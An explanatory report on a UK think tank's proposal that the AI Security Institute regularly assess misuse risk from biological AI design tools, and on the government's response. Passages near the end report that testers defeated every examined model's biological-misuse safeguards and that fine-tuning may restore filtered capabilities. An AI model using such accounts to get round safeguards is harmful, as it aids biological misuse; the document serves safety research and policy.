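# The proposal that the UK AI Security Institute assess biological design tools

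## Biological design tools and the work of the AI Security Institute

In March 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, recommended that the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) regularly assess the risk of people misusing specialised biological AI tools, in addition to its work on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. CLTR asked for a risk assessment based on published work and expert advice, and advised against starting with evaluations, which are direct tests of what a model can do.

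*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues, makes the proposal alongside recommendations on technical safeguards and guidelines for developers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) dates the paper to 27 March 2024 in *Our Work*. Sophie Rose, one of the paper's four authors, has described CLTR to a UK parliamentary committee as an independent think tank working to strengthen the government's capacity to mitigate extreme risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside government that took its current name in February 2025 and kept its initials.

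### AI-enabled biological tools

CLTR uses "AI-enabled biological tools" as an umbrella term for narrow but highly capable AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, molecular structures and genomes. "Narrow" means that each model is built for one scientific task or a few related ones. The models behind chatbots, by contrast, learn mostly from text.

The best-known use of biological design tools is predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. RFdiffusion, an academic model, helps design new proteins. A scientist specifies some features, such as a surface that will bind to a chosen target, and the model proposes a structure to match. Evo 2 was trained on genomic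 data. It predicts how genetic variants affect function and supports design at the scale of whole genomes, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

Strictly, a biological design tool proposes new sequences or structures, as RFdiffusion does. AlphaFold 2 does not meet this definition, though many writers apply the term to the whole field. CLTR's category extends beyond design to include genome assembly tools, which piece a genome together from fragments, and tools that simulate experiments. CLTR had begun sorting the field the previous autumn, when Nelson and Rose's *Report launch* described a scheme that grouped the tools by what they can do, how mature those abilities are and which uses carry a high risk of misuse.

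These tools differ from general-purpose models in ways that matter for oversight. Almost anyone can use a general-purpose model, because it takes questions and gives answers in ordinary language. A biological tool typically takes a sequence, a structure or a dataset in a specialist format and returns equally specialised output. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users of these tools have often had to choose the right one, prepare the inputs, work from a command line, write their own scripts and interpret technical output.

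A handful of companies build the leading general-purpose models, while state-of-the-art biological tools come from a broad range of university groups and firms, as Smith, Rose and colleagues point out in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. Some of these tools also need fairly little training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The paper gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which took roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> floating-point operations. A government that tries to find dangerous models by looking for very large training runs could therefore miss an important biological one.

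Many of the tools are also free to download. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, observed that academic and industrial developers often released them openly, and that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), others can remove any safeguards it had.

### Access to harm and the ceiling of harm

Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, wrote that article to separate two risks that public discussion tended to run together, and it introduced the term "biological design tool". Its argument is that large language models may widen the circle of people able to cause biological harm, while design tools may raise the worst harm that already skilled people could cause. The article sets the two effects out in a grid, which assumes that nobody puts safeguards in place:

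| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach existing capabilities |
| **With design tools** | The ceiling of capabilities rises | More people can reach the higher ceiling |

According to Sandbrink, a language model can explain science that has both peaceful and harmful uses, help with planning, and coach an inexperienced person through laboratory problems, and later systems might do much of the scientific work themselves. How far this lowers the barrier to misuse depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Coaching might supply undocumented adjustments to a procedure, since these can be put into words, but it would do little for manual skill.

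Some biologists think evolution limits how dangerous a pathogen becomes in nature, because traits that make it worse in one respect tend to weaken it in another. Sandbrink worries that good enough design tools could loosen that limit, and could make biological weapons predictable enough to interest governments that have so far found them unreliable. Using a tool this way would still take considerable skill, time and resources. Few people could do it, and very few of them would want to.

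In 2023 design tools could produce only proteins with relatively simple, single functions, and Sandbrink's article called the risks "still largely speculative". Sandbrink also acknowledged that the division between design tools and language models was not strict. Design tools might also lower barriers if their designs began to work without laboratory validation, and language models fine-tuned on biological data might become the most powerful design tools.

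Some of that convergence has happened. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent evaluations in which AI agents, meaning general-purpose models that can plan and operate software, carried out the first steps of choosing and running several biological tools. Lack of expertise is therefore less of a barrier to novices using design tools than it was when Sandbrink wrote.

Even so, the distinction explains why CLTR treated the tools as a separate problem. A test of whether a chatbot helps a novice measures access, but it shows little about how far a specialised model has extended what an expert can do. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, notes that public attention had gone mainly to the chatbots. It argues that the biological tools may pose the greater risk and will probably need their own policy response.

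### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, ministers turned the taskforce into a permanent institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper, gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments, academics and the public exchange information.

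AISI has no power to compel anyone. Its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one. Its access to unreleased models depends on companies' goodwill. Leading AI companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, and the UK Government wrote that it would "seek" the same for the new institute.

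That arrangement suits a field with a few large developers who benefit from good relations with the state. It works badly for biological tools, because a university laboratory that trains a protein model has usually made no such pledge. This is less of a problem for CLTR's purposes, because AISI could examine an openly released tool without anyone's permission, and could review published work and expert opinion without privileged access.

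Members of Parliament and peers have asked more than once whether AISI should become a regulator. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark, asked about oversight and enforcement powers, promised legislation on the most powerful systems and a consultation "in due course" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). That October Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a similar question in the Lords by describing AISI's research, including on chemical and biological risks, and repeating that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use; neither minister offered AISI any binding function.

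In October 2026, the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Elle Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. The same month, Taylor (2026) described AISI in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

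Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, had already announced AISI's change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that "Security" better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications. His first example was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

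Kyle's accompanying statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented the renaming as no change, since the new name matched "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is only partly right, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among AISI's early evaluation topics, and in February 2024 AISI published its own tests of bias in image models and in careers advice from chatbots. Biological risk was also on the founding list, and it became more prominent with the renaming. Kyle also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which suits biological design tools because they are often released openly.

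In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. As a result, part of CLTR's advice, including the request for developer guidelines, is addressed to a department that no longer exists. AISI had two dozen researchers in February 2024. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

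### Whether the proposal extends AISI's remit

Official texts from the time of CLTR's recommendation included dangerous "narrow AI" systems in AISI's scope. They used the term for systems built for specific tasks, including AI-enabled biological tools, so the recommendation did not ask AISI to take on a new subject.

The earliest of these texts is the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the Bletchley summit. It defines the "frontier" of AI as highly capable general-purpose models together with "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", and it names biotechnology and cybersecurity as domains of special concern. The declaration committed its signatories to a shared agenda but did not instruct AISI to do anything.

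The UK Government was more direct in AISI's founding paper. Under the paper's definitions, the institute's scope covers highly capable general-purpose models and also narrow AI designed for a specific task, "if the narrow system has high potential for harm". The paper added that this matched the scope of the summit. A biological tool that could materially help someone cause a catastrophe meets the condition for narrow AI on any ordinary reading. The paper did not specify who would determine which tools have such potential, or how. CLTR's proposed assessment is one way to identify them.

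*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK Government's response to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper, is harder to interpret. Published on 6 February 2024, it has a separate category for "highly capable narrow AI" and gives biology as its example of a field where such models might be used. It places these systems within the regulatory framework but says they "may require a different set of interventions" if they have dangerous capabilities. CLTR used almost the same words seven weeks later. The government also thought narrow systems were more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit, and promised to keep gathering evidence on whether they need different treatment.

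That document was about regulation, and it did not withdraw the scope that ministers had set for AISI three months before. Some of its passages, taken together, do suggest an institute for general-purpose models only. Its proposals for new duties concern developers of such models, and its glossary defines "frontier AI" as models that perform a wide variety of tasks, without the clause on narrow AI that the Bletchley text had included. It also describes AISI's job as testing "new frontier AI systems". Three days after that document appeared, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, which again counted as "advanced AI" narrow models "that could cause harm in specific domains".

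So the proposal does not extend AISI's formal remit, and the disagreement is about practice and priorities. In the same paper, the AI Safety Institute acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose which to test by estimating their risk from indicators such as training compute and expected accessibility, and said it hoped to replace these with something more rigorous. An open biological tool may be very accessible without having used an unusual amount of training compute. The paper named chemical and biological capabilities as a priority for the institute's work on misuse, but every system in its misuse case study was a language model.

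AISI built its reputation on testing models, and one could fairly argue that a periodic review of scientific literature belongs elsewhere in government. DSIT, for example, already had a Central AI Risk Function when AISI began. However, AISI's founding paper does not rule out the kind of review CLTR wanted. It defines evaluations broadly, as "systematic assessments" of a system's safety-relevant properties, and suggests that AISI might support a multidisciplinary panel of experts to contribute to risk assessment. Ministers had already redirected AISI's testing by instruction in 2025, and a regular assessment of biological tools would need a similar decision, as well as staff who know the field.

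## What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed and why

### The 2023 report on AI and biological weapons

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose's report on AI and biological weapons on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Nelson and Rose broke the development of a biological weapon into steps, from a person's first intention to do harm to a deliberate release, and examined how AI tools might affect each one. They paid particular attention to tools with specialised abilities in the life sciences. An attacker has to complete every step, so a tool that makes one step easier may add little danger if another stays hard. A government can also use the breakdown to see where it could intervene.

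The report found that specialised tools would probably shorten this chain of steps. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) explains why: the more accurately a tool predicts how a biological design will behave, the less time, money and expertise a scientist needs for laboratory tests. The paper also notes that Nelson and Rose's scheme for sorting the tools did not identify which ones were of particular concern. The regular assessment that CLTR proposed five months later would help to identify them.

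Nelson and Rose warned that without a "calibrated understanding", people might overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. Overstating it could lead governments to restrict tools that are useful in medicine and agriculture, while overlooking it could leave them unprepared for new capabilities. The public record in 2023 gave some support to both concerns. Moulange and colleagues knew of no recorded attempt to cause harm with a biological design tool, and they expected the danger to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes. They also thought that easier interfaces would eventually enable a wider range of people to misuse the tools.

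### The three recommendations

In March 2024 Smith, Rose and colleagues turned this analysis into advice for ministers in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*. They said the risks were increasing rapidly and made three recommendations.

The best-known proposal is a regular risk assessment covering the whole range of AI-enabled biological tools. It would draw on scientific papers, expert advice, professional publications and "grey" literature, which is material published outside academic journals, such as official reports. The results would keep the government up to date, help it decide which standards should apply to which models, and help researchers identify the risks that most need a remedy.

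CLTR's summary of the paper is inconsistent about who should assess the tools. The recommendation's heading names AISI, but in the text below it DSIT leads both developing and conducting the assessment. This mattered little in 2024, when AISI was part of DSIT and the department could have led the work while the institute carried it out. The government has since broken up DSIT, so only AISI still exists.

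The second recommendation is for research on technical safeguards. A biological tool might block inputs related to pathogens with high pandemic potential, block harmful sequences from its output, or restrict some capabilities to approved users. Smith and colleagues wrote only that such restrictions "could be possible", because researchers still had to develop them and test how well they worked on different tools. They asked AISI to include biological tools explicitly in its basic safety research, and asked UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, to fund work on these safeguards. The government would then have some remedies available when an assessment identified a risk.

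There was much left for such research to do, and there still is. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of the leading language models in this collection but in only 1.4% of the others.

Third, CLTR asked DSIT to write guidelines for responsible development, so that developers would not release risky models without suitable precautions. Developers would at first commit to the guidelines voluntarily, while the government looked into other ways of encouraging compliance.

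The proposal would not have created a new legal duty. Smith and colleagues thought that nobody yet understood the risks, or the possible remedies, well enough to decide what a law should cover. Scientists also use these tools widely for beneficial work, which a badly drawn law could hold back. Rose expressed the same view of regulation a month later, in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), but said the risks might eventually justify it. The proposal would still help prepare for regulation, because legislators would need an assessment that sorts tools by risk in order to write narrow rules. Smith and colleagues expected the government to need this kind of infrastructure later.

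### The case against starting with evaluations

Smith and colleagues explained in a companion post why they advised AISI against starting its work on biological tools by building tests like those it already ran on language models. They did not object to evaluations of general-purpose models. Leading companies had agreed to let AISI test their models before release and to address the problems it found, so a test of a chatbot could lead directly to a fix.

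They argued that biological tools differ too much in their inputs, outputs and internal design for one set of tests to cover them all. A test of whether a protein design tool could produce harmful proteins would be useless for a genome assembly tool, which designs no proteins. Each kind of tool also takes its own technical skill to use well, so an unskilled tester could easily conclude that a tool is harmless when a specialist would get much more out of it. Smith and colleagues noted that differences between models complicate testing even for chatbots, which have similar interfaces.

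AISI could reduce the work by testing only the riskiest tools, but it would first have to find them. With general-purpose models, it can start from a short list of leading companies. The developers of biological tools are much more scattered. Epoch AI later found that universities had produced the vast majority of the models in its survey whose origin it could trace. Companies are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, but that group includes the leading language models, so it is limited evidence that a short list would work for specialised tools.

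It was also unclear which capabilities the testers should look for. Some tools might help a person make a biological agent more dangerous, while others might reduce how much laboratory testing is needed. Smith and colleagues did not think anyone knew which step in developing a weapon was the greatest bottleneck, and therefore which kind of help was most worrying. Until someone works this out, a government that builds tests is guessing which ones it needs. The most worrying kind of help may also depend on the attacker. A group with few resources might gain most from a tool that makes known agents cheaper to produce, while a well-funded group might gain most from one that helps design new agents.

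Testing could also create a hazard. To find out whether a tool can perform a task that a weapon developer would need, testers may have to perform the task, and their records could help anyone who got hold of them. Halstead argues in the GovAI post that a chatbot test mostly checks whether the model can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, while a test of a biological tool may have to establish whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet. Testers might have to make and study the result in a laboratory to confirm the answer. Halstead considers this too risky and expensive to be a sensible starting point.

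A literature review avoids most of these problems. It costs less per tool, so the government can cover the whole field without first choosing a few tools to test, and it does not aim to discover anything new. A list of worrying publications would still be useful to someone who wanted to cause harm, so Halstead would keep the results private.

### Training compute as a filter

Smith and colleagues also rejected training compute as a criterion for choosing which tools to test. Governments like to use it for general-purpose models because language models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and because only rich companies can afford the largest training runs, so a rule based on compute exempts small developers. CLTR's counterexample was AlphaFold 2, which was trained with roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP).

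The EU and the US had compute thresholds in law, or close to it, when CLTR wrote. Halstead explains that under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for models in general and 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above the lower threshold had to report to the federal government on their cybersecurity, red-teaming and other risk management, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

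AlphaFold 2 falls below all three thresholds. The lowest, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, is about 33 times the 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP used for AlphaFold 2. The table also includes RoseTTAFold, a popular open tool for predicting protein structure, which Moulange and colleagues estimated used at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

| Threshold | FLOP | AlphaFold 2 is below it by a factor of | RoseTTAFold is below it by a factor of |
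|---|---|---|---|
| US order, biological sequence data (revoked) | 10<sup>23</sup> | about 33 | about 270 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>25</sup> | about 3,300 | about 27,000 |
| US order, models in general (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> | about 33,000 | about 270,000 |

Moulange and colleagues put the gap between RoseTTAFold and the biological threshold at three orders of magnitude. The actual factor is 270, but the rounding doesn't undermine their argument. They calculated that anyone could repeat the training run in four weeks on eight graphics processors, for about $10,000 at 2023 cloud prices.

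The lowest threshold, which the US had written specifically for biology, was still about 30 times too high to cover AlphaFold 2, one of the best-known tools in the field. Halstead found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. A government could lower the threshold enough to cover AlphaFold 2, but it would then collect reports on many other tools, most of which, in Halstead's view, pose limited risk. The EU's threshold would not cover AlphaFold 2 at any level, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

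These numbers show that compute is a poor guide to a tool's scientific importance, but not that it misses dangerous tools, since CLTR cited AlphaFold 2 as an example of an advanced tool and never called it a threat. Compute is also more informative for some kinds of tool than for others. Protein language models learn from sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and Epoch AI found that the leading ones use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. In its larger survey, Epoch could estimate compute for only a small share of the models, and those estimates ranged from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A model at the top of that range would have used ten times the compute set by the American biological threshold and a tenth of that set by the EU threshold.

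Even so, the evidence since 2024 mostly favours CLTR on this point. Epoch AI, which usually focuses on compute, concluded that the supply and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for misuse-related capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets out the advantages of such thresholds for general-purpose models but accepts that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks.

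### From broad review to testing

CLTR left room for evaluations later on. The companion post describes a procedure in which each stage decides whether the next is worth doing:

1. Assessors review the literature and consult experts across many sub-categories of tool, and pick out those that look high-risk.
2. For each high-risk sub-category, they ask whether they already know enough for the government to make a decision. If they do, testing is unlikely to justify its cost and its dangers.
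3. If they do not, people with relevant expertise red-team some of the models, probing them directly for harmful output.
4. Where red-teaming uncovers a harmful capability, developers of tests can build an automated evaluation that measures the same capability in future models.

The last two stages can inform each other. If an automated test shows that a model gives harmful information in one area, red-teamers might then probe it in another. Smith and colleagues left open whether the process would get this far. They said it was unclear whether evaluations of biological tools would be valuable or even advisable, and wanted the government to settle that question as the assessments proceeded.

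The order makes sense because the early stages produce information that the later ones need. If a review finds one sub-category far more worrying than the rest, AISI will know which specialists to hire and what to test for. The review may also identify a better warning sign than compute. CLTR and RAND Europe later sorted the field this way in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools.

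In the second stage, assessors have to judge whether published work has told them enough. Scientists usually publish what a tool does well, and few investigate how someone could misuse it. In Epoch AI's survey, only 2.3% of models had any reported risk-related evaluation, and most of those were leading language models. Assessors would therefore often have to infer the potential for misuse from ordinary scientific results, which is one reason CLTR wanted them to consult experts as well as read papers.

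### Related proposals

Halstead's post is the closest to CLTR's proposal. Halstead recommends recurring reviews of the published literature as a natural first step for governments, and credits CLTR with the argument that they are safer and more practical than red-teaming. In Halstead's slightly more detailed description of the method, officials would first list potentially dangerous capabilities and estimate how much risk each would create. They would then search papers from universities and industry for signs that released models have those capabilities.

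Halstead trusts voluntary measures less than CLTR did. A large and varied set of developers is harder to hold to shared norms than a handful of companies, and open release weakens any safeguards the developers adopt. If governments decide that safeguards are necessary, Halstead expects they will have to rely heavily on regulation, and they might eventually require developers to get approval before publishing especially high-risk tools. The post also calls for mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders, in which companies that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous sequences. Screening reduces the risk from a harmful design whichever tool produced it, although better tools may in time make such designs harder to recognise. CLTR's three recommendations do not include screening, but the think tank had published a separate paper on it in November 2023.

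A few months before CLTR's policy paper, Moulange and colleagues had reached much the same conclusions that limits on compute would do little, that developers were numerous and often non-commercial, and that open release made safeguards hard to maintain. Out of 25 possible measures, they picked seven as particularly promising. The first on their list was model evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which CLTR advised the government not to start with. The 25 did not include a regular literature review by government.

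Richard Moulange is listed as an author on both papers, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The 2023 paper lists measures for developers and governments anywhere, with little about which should come first, while CLTR was advising one government on its next steps. Someone could consistently believe that evaluations are promising in the long run and that the UK should start by reading the literature.

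These three works are also not independent, because the people involved overlap. Moulange and colleagues thanked Rose, Nelson and Smith for comments on their draft, and Halstead thanked Moulange, Nelson and Smith. All three works express doubt that compute is a good filter, and Epoch AI's data support that doubt. Only CLTR and Halstead argue that a literature review should come before testing. Halstead cites CLTR on this point and received comments from three people who co-wrote its policy paper, so their agreement adds little independent support.

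## What the UK government has done

The UK government does not appear to have published a direct reply to CLTR's recommendation. Its position can be inferred from ministers' statements to Parliament, two progress reports on biological security and AISI's publications. AISI has advertised for specialists in biological models, and in October 2026 it published research on safeguards for protein models. But neither AISI nor any department seems to have published a regular risk assessment of the whole field. Ministers have said only that they would look at the options for legislation.

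### The Lords inquiry

Sophie Rose of CLTR gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 30 April 2024, within five weeks of CLTR publishing its paper. The committee was holding an inquiry into engineering biology, the use of synthetic biology to solve practical problems. Rose said that specialised AI tools could already supply a piece of information useful to someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, but she did not expect someone with undergraduate training in biology to be able to do so.

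Lord Drayson asked what research the government should support on guardrails for large language models. Rose answered that it should fund bodies such as AISI to find out what models can do and how dangerous each ability would be in the hands of different attackers. Rose said AISI should repeat this work periodically so that the government would notice when a worrying ability improved. The question was about language models, so the answer is only indirect evidence of what CLTR wanted for biological tools. But when Lord Lucas later asked for three recommendations to the next government, Rose's first was a process for assessing risks across engineering biology as a whole. This would let ministers act quickly if a risk passed the level they were comfortable with and help them avoid controls heavier than the risk justified.

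Rose's other two recommendations were better screening of DNA orders and closer oversight of research that others could misuse. The second witness, Piers Millett, runs the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which was about to launch a free screening tool. Millett argued that the authorities have a much better chance of stopping an attacker when a digital design has to be made into physical DNA.

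The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Don't fail to scale* came out on 14 January 2025. Its biosecurity recommendations covered disease surveillance, DNA synthesis screening and laboratory safety, all of which the two witnesses had discussed. It made no recommendation on AI tools, so the government had no proposal like CLTR's to accept or reject in its formal reply.

The UK government published its reply, *Government response to Don't fail to scale* (2025), on 17 March. Baroness Brown, who had chaired the inquiry, told the Lords in April that the reply described ongoing policies and left many details to the coming spending review and industrial strategy (Hansard, 2025). Neither her speech nor a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Will the UK government implement recommendations for the engineering biology sector?* (2025), mentions AI-enabled biological tools. Both were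 mainly about growing the industry, so this is weak evidence that the reply leaves them out too.

In the same debate, several peers asked about safety. Lord Vallance, the science minister, responded by listing what the government's Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel had examined. The list included DNA synthesis, experiments that give pathogens new abilities, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but not AI tools.

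Three months later, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) listed five priorities that DSIT had identified with the panel's support, including the convergence of engineering biology with technologies such as AI. Rose and Millett both sat on the panel in 2024, when it was called the Biosecurity Leadership Council. Officials therefore had a regular opportunity to hear CLTR's views, although they never answered its paper in public.

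### AI as a possible exception

The government came closest to stating a policy on AI and biology in April 2025, when it replied to the Regulatory Horizons Council, a group of experts that advises ministers on regulating new technology. The council had recommended governing engineering biology products by their properties and not by the technology used to make them. Under this principle, a regulator would ask whether a new food or medicine is safe, and would not treat it differently because someone used AI to design it.

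The UK government's *Governance of Engineering Biology* (2025) only partly accepts this. It agrees that rules based solely on the underlying technology could stifle innovation, but says such rules might make sense for synthetic DNA and for the convergence of AI and biology. It says the convergence might need its own governance because AI has "latent and unpredictable capabilities" and because people can use the combination for good or harm.

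This exception matters for biological design tools because the risk can arise before a product exists to regulate. A university group that publishes a protein design model has not put a medicine or food on the market, so a regulator that looks only at products may never examine the model. The government accepted the reasoning for a separate approach, but it said only that governance "may" be required and proposed no measure.

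Ministers rejected a recommendation to encourage companies to make a formal commitment to responsible innovation. They preferred guidance, which they said could avoid unnecessary burdens on innovators and let officials test proposed safeguards in practice. They kept regulation as an option.

The government published voluntary screening guidance for DNA synthesis in October 2024 and said it could later make the guidance statutory. By July 2026 it had surveyed companies and researchers on how widely they followed the guidance, and it planned to decide within a year whether to make the guidance law. It was taking a similar approach with guidance for organisations that hold large collections of human genomic data.

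CLTR's request for developer guidelines would fit this pattern, since it too began with voluntary compliance. Yet neither of the government's progress reports lists guidelines for developers of biological AI tools among its achievements in responsible innovation. The nearest equivalent is a revised statement by the research funder UKRI on what it expects of the people and organisations it funds when their work could be misused. The statement could apply to a university group building a tool with UKRI money, but not to a company or foreign laboratory working without UKRI funding.

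### AISI's tests of general-purpose models

In its July 2025 progress report, the UK government said it had established a "standing capability" to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. It also said it had worked with companies to reduce the risks and to develop the companies' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This wording could cover specialised tools, but the reference to companies and thresholds fits AISI's work with the large developers of general-purpose models.

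AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the fullest public account of that work. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI wrote that it primarily evaluates large language models, and all the report's main findings in biology are about them.

AISI measured models' scientific knowledge with two private tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts, most of them with PhDs, scored 38% on the biology test. Models first beat the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, or roughly 61%. Some questions are about the output of computational tools, so the tests give some indication of whether a chatbot could help someone understand a biological tool's output.

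Models did even better at diagnosing failed experiments. Every frontier model AISI was testing by late 2025 outperformed the experts, and the best scored almost 90% higher. These results are relevant to the worry Rose had described to the Lords, that a chatbot could give a novice the kind of live advice that usually comes from a senior colleague.

Scores on written questions do not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, so AISI also studied people. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a difficult procedure, compared with non-experts using only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so some benefit is very likely, but its size is uncertain. AISI added that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard practical tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no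 figures for this, and the more capable or determined participants may have used the model more.

In the experiment closest to CLTR's subject, AISI gave AI agents web search and bioinformatics software and tested them on a common task in genetic design. The agents had become good at finding the right sequences in online databases but still struggled to assemble a complete design. That finding covers models released up to October 2025 and quickly became outdated, as the Frontier Model Forum's 2026 evidence on agents shows.

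AISI also tested safeguards and found a way round them in every system it examined, but this was getting harder. For biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. AISI saw much less progress in safeguarding models whose weights anyone can download. The weights of many biological tools can be downloaded in this way.

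These substantial results support the government's decision to take chatbots seriously as a biological risk, but they concern how easily people could cause harm rather than how severe the worst harm could be.

The trends report (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) lists a Sophie Rose and a Jonas Sandbrink among its dozens of authors. Rose is probably the CLTR witness, and Sandbrink is probably the Oxford researcher who introduced the term "biological design tool". If so, AISI has had staff who know the case for assessing such tools very well.

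### AISI's work on specialised tools

AISI was recruiting for work on specialised models within a year of CLTR's paper. By January 2025 it had advertised for a *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*, who would be an expert in machine learning applied to engineering biology or chemistry. That spring it advertised for a *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, whose duties included evaluating "frontier biological models". Applicants needed experience with protein or genomic language models, structure prediction or protein design, and the advert gave AlphaFold and RFdiffusion as examples.

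An undated advert describes AISI's chemical and biological team as having around 20 people. AISI made the team responsible for understanding the capabilities of large language models, open-source tools and "narrow AI biological tools". The new recruit would help lead the team and run a group researching specialised models. AISI's *Research Scientist* advert also includes work on how universities and companies use different AI tools, and on which capabilities would indicate a higher risk. A CLTR-style assessment would have to answer these questions, among others.

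Job adverts are evidence of AISI's plans, but it may not have filled every role or finished the work. Published research is better evidence, and two posts AISI released on 26 October 2026 show that it studies specialised tools themselves.

One AISI study examines data filtering in protein models with downloadable weights. Filtering removes hazardous material from the data before training. Users can't switch it off, unlike a filter on a chatbot's answers. AISI found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, in which someone trains a released model further on new data. A person with the right data and skills might be able to restore what the developer left out.

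For the other post, AISI tested whether leading AI coding agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information. A developer worried about misuse can keep a tool's weights private and let only approved users run it, but this gives much less protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from the scientific paper. The experiment also connects AISI's two lines of work by using general-purpose models to study the security of specialised ones.

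This research closely matches CLTR's second recommendation, on technical safeguards. It does not fulfil the first, because studying one safeguard in one family of models cannot show ministers which of the hundreds of available tools deserve attention. AISI has also started with experiments rather than the literature. Its stated aim was to test protections, not to look for dangerous capabilities, but researchers can hardly judge whether filtering works without measuring some of what the model can still do.

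AISI says in its research agenda that its work is too sensitive for it to disclose all its methods and research objectives, so it could already have assessed biological tools confidentially. If it has, outsiders cannot check whether it does so regularly or covers the whole field, and developers cannot learn from the assessment.

### Reasons for the government's approach

No minister seems to have said publicly why the government has not adopted CLTR's assessment, but its stated reasons for its wider policy explain much of what it has done.

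AISI's decision to put general-purpose models first is easy to defend. These models have developed rapidly, AISI has evidence that they help novices with laboratory work, and their developers cooperate with its testers. With a limited number of biologists, AISI could reasonably expect to reduce more risk by testing these models than by surveying tools that only specialists could use. This argument weakens as AI agents learn to operate the specialist tools for novices.

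The government also wants to avoid holding back useful science. Vallance told the Lords that the UK has about 1,000 engineering biology companies, and ministers expect the sector to add to economic growth. Public bodies also use the tools. The UK Health Security Agency has set up AI tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu could infect humans, according to the government's progress report for the year to July 2026, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The government calls these "AI-enabled Biological Tools", which is CLTR's term.

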